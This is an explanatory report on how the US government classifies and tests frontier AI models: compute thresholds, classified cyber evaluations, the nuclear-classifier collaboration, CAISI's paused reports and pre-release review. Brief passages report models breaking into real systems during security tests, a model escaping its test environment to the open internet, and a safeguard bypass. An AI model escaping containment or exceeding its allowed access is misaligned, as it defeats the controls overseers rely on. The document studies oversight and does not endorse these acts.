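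Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) would take an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would cross that threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have stopped at 16 trillion and probably lost very little performance. Under the investment rules, the 15-trillion-token model would be at nine times the level for a ban.

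Using a model's total number of parameters can also make the compute estimate too high. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴. That is below the threshold for the investment ban, although an American investor would still have to notify the Treasury.

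A computing threshold is easy to apply, hard to dispute, and gives developers time to plan. But computing power is only a proxy for the abilities that worry officials. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Distillation has a similar effect, because the formula counts the computing used to train the copy but not the original. A model can also become more capable after its main training run if a company gives it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

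The threshold also covers models that pose little danger. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations are subject to the same requirements even if one is highly capable at hacking and the other mainly generates video. Computing power probably works better as a first filter for choosing which models to test than as a measure of danger.

### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses the classified cyber test instead of a computing threshold. Its text in the Federal Register requires the NSA's director to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of Defense before deciding at what level a model counts as a covered frontier model.

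Trump did not explain in the order why he preferred a test, but there are good reasons to. A particular skill had alarmed officials that spring, and a test measures it more directly than a count of operations can. The tier can therefore include a small model that has the skill and leave out a large one that lacks it, which also suits an administration that promised in the same order not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The agencies can raise or lower the threshold as attackers and defenders improve, without having to guess how much computing a dangerous model will need next year.

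Sorting models this way requires a test, which the agencies had 60 days to set up. They must keep replacing it, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was. To sort models by biological risk as well, the government would need another test and specialists able to judge the answers.

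Another drawback is that developers cannot know the test result in advance. A company can estimate how much computing it will use before it buys any chips, but it can test a model only once a testable version exists, perhaps after spending a great deal of money. The threshold is also secret, which makes planning harder still. Developers can ask the government to assess a model during development, which helps, but the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". One advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot easily stop just short of the threshold, as they could with 10²⁶.

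Test results also depend on the tester. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Evaluators who see a model break into a well-defended network know it has that ability, but if it fails, a more patient attacker might still succeed with the same model.

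Finally, the tier can include only models that the government gets to test, and developers take part voluntarily. A top NSA official said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Two systems under the three methods

An agency might use a fairly simple model, with 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of records, to rank people by how closely to watch them. The 2024 framework would have banned the model if it ranked people solely by the protests they attended or the opinions they expressed. If it drew on wider evidence to label them as security threats, it would normally have been classed as high-impact, and the agency would have had to test it, check it for discriminatory errors and train the analysts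 who relied on it.

Today the answer depends mostly on where the tool runs. A civilian department that used it on an ordinary network would have to apply M-25-21 if the ranking was a principal basis for its decisions. The department might argue, as Kupor suggests for hiring, that analysts decide for themselves. An intelligence agency would be exempt, and on a classified network the tool would fall under the unpublished policy, if there is one.

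The other two methods would miss the tool. Its training would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 17 million times fewer than 10²⁶. A test of hacking skill would find nothing, because the tool cannot hack. The harm comes from the power of the agency that acts on the list, and a very simple program can produce a harmful list. The Treasury's investment rules would still apply if a Chinese company were building the tool for mass surveillance, but only because those rules cover some intended uses as well as computing thresholds.

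For a general model that is very good at finding software flaws, the 2024 framework would have applied only to how government agencies used it. Deploying it in malicious software that spread without human oversight would have been high-impact. Searching an agency's own systems for flaws was not on the list of high-impact uses, though it might still have met the general definition of high-impact if the agency acted on the results in a risky way. The framework would not have covered a criminal who used the same model.

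Under the 2023 order, the developer of the same model would have had to report it if it had a trillion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, but not if it was trained on 15 trillion. The model would probably have been about as good at finding flaws in both cases. A smaller model distilled from it might keep much of that skill and fall far below the reporting threshold.

The 2026 test is much better suited to this model. If the developer submits the model and it scores above the secret threshold, the NSA's director can designate it regardless of its size. But a foreign company that plans to publish a model's weights has little reason to submit the model to the NSA first. The agency could download and test it after publication, but by then attackers could have downloaded it too.

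## How is an AI model tested in secret, and can anyone check the result?

A classified evaluation is a test of a model whose questions, methods, threshold or results are state secrets. American agencies have run such tests since at least 2024, well before Executive Order 14409 called for a secret cyber test. Outsiders know that the tests take place, roughly who runs them and, in one case, what the developer built afterwards. No agency appears to have published a full account of one, so outsiders can check very little.

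### The steps of a classified evaluation

The sequence below is partly a reconstruction. Officials and developers have described some steps, and the rest follow from what the work would need.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers | Most of the terms |
| Access to the model | Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards | Whether an agency holds the weights or only sends questions |
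| Place | Nuclear officials tested Claude in a "secure environment" | The kind of building and network |
| Testers | Nuclear agency staff, and experts from several other agencies | Which clearances they hold |
| Questions | Broad subjects, such as nuclear weapons and hacking | That some questions come from secret knowledge |
| Comparison | Public tests compare models with each other and with the time a human expert needs | That secret tests do the same |
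| Feedback | The nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs | How much other developers learn |

The agreement presumably settles who may use the unreleased model, how the agency will protect it and what happens to the results.

Testers then need a way to question the model. The easiest way is to leave it on the developer's computers and send questions over the internet, which keeps the weights in one place. But the developer could read the questions, so this does not work for secret ones. An agency could instead run a copy of the weights on its own isolated network, but that gives thieves and foreign spies a second target. A cloud company that already serves classified networks could also host the model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) mentions such a partnership, where Palantir and Amazon Web Services helped Anthropic offer Claude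 to US intelligence agencies, though nobody has confirmed that testers used it.

Removing a model's safeguards can greatly change its score. If a model could answer every dangerous question correctly but its safeguards blocked 70 per cent of them, the public version would score 30 per cent and the version without safeguards would score 100 per cent. Testers also have to test the public version to learn how much an ordinary user could get out of the model.

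The secure facility protects both the agency's secrets and the developer's. Testers would typically work in a guarded room without phones, on a network not connected to the internet. Isolation also keeps the model from reaching outside systems, which matters in cyber tests because several companies' models got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

Many test questions about nuclear weapons have secret answers, so only people with the right clearances can write and mark them. These testers may check whether a model gives accurate information that goes beyond public sources, or whether it can notice and correct a beginner's mistake. A model might also work out a secret fact by combining public ones, and its answer could then be secret too. Anthropic says in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that it works with the government because this information is sensitive.

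A model's test score means little on its own, because a search engine might give the same dangerous answer in a minute. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what similar people achieve with the tools they already have. The subject is still new, and in late November the government was asking for comments on a first draft of its guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

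Suppose testers give 100 people a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one, and let half of them use the model. If 20 of the 50 with the model succeed (40 per cent) and 12 of the 50 without it do (24 per cent), the estimated uplift is 16 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the result is consistent with anything from no effect to an uplift of about 34 points. An official who saw only the 16-point figure would be far too confident in it. No public information shows whether the secret tests include a control group or how large their samples are.

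Finally, the agency decides what to tell the developer. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. Both are harder when the findings are secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that developers' staff without security clearances may never learn how their own model performed.

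### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

The best-documented case is the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024. The agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models, or trying to misuse them to find weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the purpose somewhat differently, as finding ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments. The two purposes may well overlap, since an agency that wants to run a model on a secret network also needs to know what the model might reveal.

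Neither Anthropic nor the agency has published what the testers asked or how often Claude gave a dangerous answer. The only published numbers are about a classifier they built together afterwards, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

The agency and Anthropic had to build the classifier without showing each other their secrets. The agency listed signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. To protect its users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent, which it generated from the agency's examples. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI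 talk*. The agency checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Anthropic does not say how many prompts were harmful, but these percentages imply about 73 per cent. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 innocent ones.

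No false alarms in 80 innocent prompts is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of innocent conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of passing such a test without a mistake. Even a much lower rate could matter, because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. If 10 conversations in 100,000 were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the classifier would flag about 9 harmful conversations and 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

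The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. These prompts are better evidence than the artificial ones because nobody wrote them with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic does not say how many there were.

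The agency's check is also limited because the agency's own knowledge shaped both the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. If its experts left a danger off their list, the classifier would probably miss it and the test would probably not reveal the mistake. Someone with a different list could find the gap, but only a few people are qualified to write one, and most of them presumably work for the same government.

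### CAISI's evaluations and the halt to its reports

CAISI works with more developers and covers more kinds of risk. Besides the three agreements it announced in May 2026, it has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. These continue under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The TRAINS Taskforce draws its experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

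NIST gave no breakdown of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations by developer, risk or outcome, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved secret material or whether any led a company to change or delay a model.

The office is small for this work. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts its budget at $15 million a year, somewhat above ABC News' figure, and calls for at least $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed raising the budget to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he could not know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported it. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. One left in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July after three months.

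In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

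The report appears broadly right. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the restriction and to explain why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers.

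The halt was still in force when ABC News reported on it in November, but it was not complete. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI may have been freer to publish because it was working with a foreign partner, although no official has said so. CAISI also kept publishing guidance on methods, including the November draft on uplift. Publishing such guidance does not require it to disclose anything about an American company's model.

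Some findings on Chinese models disappeared too. The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna complained that CAISI's reports no longer covered this. Publishing such results would probably not help an attacker, so protecting secrets does not seem a good explanation for the omission.

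### The NSA and Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 40 organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own systems. The NSA was using it by April, but CISA had received only a briefing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities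 within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference matters because finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion. An attacker may be unable to reach the flawed program, or another defence may block the attack. If the official is right, Warner either misunderstood the briefing or oversimplified it. But the official did not say how many systems the agencies tested, or whether Mythos eventually got into any of them. The government also has an interest in playing down weaknesses in its own networks. Neither account is detailed enough to count as a test result.

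Warner's account also changed as others repeated it. He had referred to "our classified systems", which could mean those of the whole government. Chomsky wrote in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that the model had entered almost all of the NSA's own systems, and identified it as Mythos 5. The official quoted by the Associated Press referred only to Mythos, so it is not certain which version the agencies tested.

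To judge the result, a reader would need to know what access the testers gave Mythos at the start, how many attempts it had and whether anyone was defending the systems. It would also help to know whether other models could find the same flaws. After the government restricted Anthropic's newest models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to it in June to say that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The NSA may have evidence that settles the question, but it has not released any.

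### What a public test lets people check

The joint report on Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives most of the details that are missing for Mythos. It describes two main tests. One, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The testers give the model a flaw and record how far it gets towards taking control of the program.

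Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the best cyber skills. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench measures the stages of an attack separately, whereas Warner and the anonymous official did not make clear which stage Mythos had reached.

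The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the path in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

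The testers also said the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way through. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the path but not how reliably.

The report also combines results from different tasks into a single score, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task:

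odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If the weaker model solves a task 20 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points ahead would have odds of 10 to 4, so it should solve the task about 71 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the others. Readers can see this and give the score less weight.

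CAISI has also published reports on other Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks and one internal test, in which the model had to translate software tools from one programming language to another. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results for open-weight models on short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks.

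Outsiders can also test open-weight models. Khanna cites a researcher who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. That finding came from neither government's tests. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased American model, so CAISI's report may be the only independent evidence they get about it.

Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and its score then rises even if the model has not become more capable. In July 2026, NIST announced a possible remedy, a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, they cannot train on it, and NIST can still explain what it measured and publish the scores.

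### How much needs to be secret?

Agencies have good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret. A list of the steps that experts think hardest to work out would help someone trying to build a weapon, even without the answers. Secret questions also stay useful for longer, because developers cannot train models on them. Hickok, who is critical of the secrecy, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which methods of attack the government can and cannot detect. Results can be sensitive too. If Mythos did find flaws in classified networks, the government had to keep the details secret at least until it had fixed the flaws.

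These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. An agency could publish the number of questions, the number of attempts, the time allowed, the state of the safeguards, the comparison group and the margin of error without revealing any of the questions. Publishing scores is harder to justify, because criminals could use a high score to choose which model to steal or buy access to. But developers often advertise their models' abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so criminals would not always learn much from an official score.

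Without such details, nobody outside can look for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a model that its developer trained on similar questions. Developers and rival laboratories have a reason to find these errors in a public test, but only the people who ran a secret test, and colleagues with the right clearances, can look for them.

If testers wrongly clear a dangerous model, attacks may eventually expose the mistake, but only after people have been harmed. If testers wrongly judge a safe model too dangerous, the government may hold it back, and there may never be any evidence that it was safe. An agency that learns of its mistakes only through attacks will tend to become more cautious over time, whether or not caution is justified.

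AI testing is also a new field. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". There is no obvious reason to expect fewer mistakes in secret tests, which fewer people can examine.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Department of Defense, the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security work, including at different levels of classification. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the White House would review the methods before publication "where appropriate".

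No public version of the methods appears to have come out by early December. The agencies may have finished them and kept them secret, or they may have missed the deadline. General methods could have been published without any secret questions. Contractors could have used them to prepare, and outside experts could have pointed out mistakes before the agencies relied on them.

The White House showed similar reluctance over its voluntary testing framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it probably contained little that needed protection. A company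 that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what the framework involved.

### Proposals for outside checks

A second laboratory could catch errors without publishing secrets. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profit organisations run these laboratories for the government; examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still make the final decision.

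The centres named in the proposal have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They are less independent of the government, because they already work with the agencies whose tests they would check, and the department that includes the NSA would choose them. A centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its test was badly designed.

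A second test would still be valuable if the centre wrote its own questions and finished before seeing the NSA's result. If each tester had a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But two government laboratories would have similar training and tools, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second test would help less. It would help even less if the centre only reviewed the NSA's paperwork.

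Liu accepts that another assessor would require more time and money. The government has early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, so the two laboratories would probably have to work at the same time. That seems manageable for a few models a year but difficult for dozens.

Liu's other proposal is easier to support. Under it, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, an organisation that gets a covered frontier model before the public does. The criteria would describe what a partner must be able to do without revealing anything about the secret test. A hospital group could see whether it qualified, and a company the government rejected could at least argue that it met the published standard.

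Private auditors are another option. Sexton discusses bills under which the government would license independent verification organisations to check developers' safety claims. These organisations might be less exposed to political pressure than a federal office, but the developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers currently either test their own models or choose the company that tests them. Such a body could improve public testing, but it would not give anyone access to the secret tests.

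More open testing would also let outsiders report problems that government testers miss. According to Sexton, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not as a result of a systematic evaluation. The officials who received the warning had not taken part in the earlier tests.

Congress can ask for secret results, but so far it has not been a very effective check. When Senator Warner repeated a striking claim from an oral briefing, the agency declined to comment, and the public had no document to check the claim against. Hickok criticises Executive Order 14409 for not requiring an unclassified summary for Congress and for giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. The office could still audit an intelligence agency because its powers come from statute,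 but the audit is likely to be slow if the agency resists.

As a reasonable minimum, the NSA could publish a short annual report stating how many models it tested, how many passed the threshold, how many a second laboratory retested and how often the two disagreed. None of those numbers would help an attacker much. Auditors with clearances could check the answer keys, the models' recorded answers and the marking for a sample of the tests. Senator Ted Budd's office and Khanna both published requests for more openness from the administration, which suggests some support in each party, but a letter from a member of Congress does not oblige an agency to publish anything.

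## How does the United States review AI models before release?

No US statute requires a company to show the government an AI model before releasing it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets companies volunteer to give agencies brief early access to the models that are best at hacking. Officials have gone further than the order describes. In June, before the voluntary process was ready, they asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. By the autumn, according to several news outlets, they had also asked companies to stop some of their code-breaking research.

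### The process in Executive Order 14409

In section 3 of the order, Trump made three officials responsible for the process: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA). They only have to consult the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Banks have a lot to lose from hackers, which may explain the Treasury's leading role. In the same order, Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

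The text in the Federal Register sets out four steps:

1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmark, a standard test of models' cyber abilities, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
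4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have access from 30 January. If the public release followed six weeks after the partners' release, it would fall on 12 April, 72 days after the government's access began. Trump's order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' stage, so developers cannot tell from it how long the whole process will take. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Companies now release new models every few months, so a wait that long could have delayed a model until a competitor had overtaken it.

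The partners' stage is meant to give defenders a head start. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so they can find flaws in their own systems before criminals use the same models to find them. Many of these organisations have few security staff, so the companies that write their software may be more useful partners.

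The order sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a model is covered, and it gives developers no way to appeal the decision. It is unclear what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. They could ask the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

The clause that rules out mandatory licensing only stops agencies from treating section 3 as the source of a licensing power. They can still use powers that Congress has given them in other laws, which the order expressly preserves. The administration relied on export law, for example, when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A developer that thought officials had turned the voluntary process into a licence would have to sue under some other law, and an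 informal request is hard to challenge because there may be no official decision for a judge to review.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It received clearance for a broad release in July, so the restriction lasted five weeks at most.

The agencies had not finished the voluntary framework when officials dealt with GPT-5.6, though they may have followed a draft. Trump had given the agencies 60 days, which ended on Saturday 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework was ready.

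Much as in the process set out in the order, a small group of users got access first and the public later. But here the government made the first approach, which the order leaves to the developer. No known law required OpenAI to agree. That same month, however, officials used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, which shows that they could restrict a company's models without its consent.

The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters especially to Britain's AI Security Institute, which could not start testing American models until their release if developers were barred from sharing them earlier.

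Later in August, the NSA's deputy director expressed a wish for access to "all" AI models. That goes much further than the order, which lets developers decide whether to participate. The agency has a practical reason to want this access, because it cannot know whether a model crosses the threshold until it has tested it.

The order contains no exemption for open-weight models. Whether a model is covered depends on its cyber abilities, and the licensing clause refers to the "publication" of models as well as their release. Some reports suggest that the secret framework exempts open-weight models, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

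An exemption for open-weight models would fit the administration's support for American ones, which it sees as an answer to Chinese ones. But it would make little sense as a security measure, because nobody can recall published weights, so a government test could change the outcome only in the weeks before release. An exemption would also be hard to reconcile with the NSA's wish to see everything.

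### The encryption episode

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. With RSA, a widely used method, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an eavesdropper must find the primes from their product. Someone who found a fast way to do this could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that show who made a piece of software. Mathematicians have looked for such shortcuts for decades, and AI models have recently become very good at mathematics.

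On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by both today's computers and future quantum ones. One reason to hurry is that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

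Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers cannot simply correct a mistake in the software. The companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

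A real weakness in an encryption method may still be impractical to exploit. Attackers using the best published methods would need roughly 2¹¹² steps to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key, a common size. If someone found a method 4,096 times faster, attackers would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 400 years on a computer that performed 10²⁰ steps a second. The NSA suggests larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. By the same estimates, a 3,072-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break. These figures only illustrate the scale, because neither the companies nor the agencies have said which methods the discoveries affect or by how much.

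The announcement still alarmed people. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla brought forward their moves to newer encryption. It also caused some confusion, because Anthropic had just published separate research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The company said those results had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the joint statement describes the two sets of findings as unrelated. The NSA has not changed its advice to adopt the new standards.

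*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies agreed to pause.

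Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google's work had largely stopped in November. The Information and the New York Times had already reported the pause at OpenAI. On 8 December, the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

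Some parts of this story are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI, all on the record |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are limiting their models' help with new attacks on encryption | Both companies, on the record |
| The NSA or the administration asked companies to pause research | Several outlets, citing unnamed sources or none; the NSA has pushed back |
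| Google paused its research too | Reuters' two unnamed sources, in Geo News |
| The NSA may require security clearances and a first look at findings | The same two sources |
| Three developers reported faster progress than expected | VandeHei, who names no source |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei alone, who names no models |

The last claim would matter most for pre-release review. VandeHei may have been counting cases that were already public, such as GPT-5.6 and the Anthropic models that officials restricted in June. If he meant other models, the claim would mean that the government has been stopping releases without the public knowing. He describes the NSA's scrutiny as "like a secret regulatory regime" in some ways. Until another outlet or a developer confirms his claim, it is weak evidence that the government secretly blocks releases.

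In their joint statement, the companies defended the research and did not mention a pause. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their statement reads like a polite disagreement with the NSA. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating in a podcast the next day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

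The NSA is also considering lasting rules. According to Reuters' sources, it has shown companies proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can learn about weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. They would be the toughest US restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

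The process in Executive Order 14409 includes none of this. Section 3 concerns access to a model that a developer has built and plans to release. A research pause comes much earlier and can stop a company from learning what its model can do. Clearances could also exclude many foreign experts at American AI companies. One source said some cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

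A pause might be justified if it gave defenders enough time to replace weak encryption, but the timetable makes this doubtful. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Even the companies' accelerated plans run to mid-2027, while federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A 90-day lead is too short for a change that takes years. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The 90-day estimate concerns models in general, however, and the American lead in code-breaking could be longer.

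Keeping the methods secret is easier to justify than stopping the research. If the companies had published a working shortcut, attackers could have used it immediately. With a general warning, defenders know they need to act, but attackers don't learn the method. The companies and agencies chose to keep the methods secret, which doesn't require anyone to stop looking for weaknesses.

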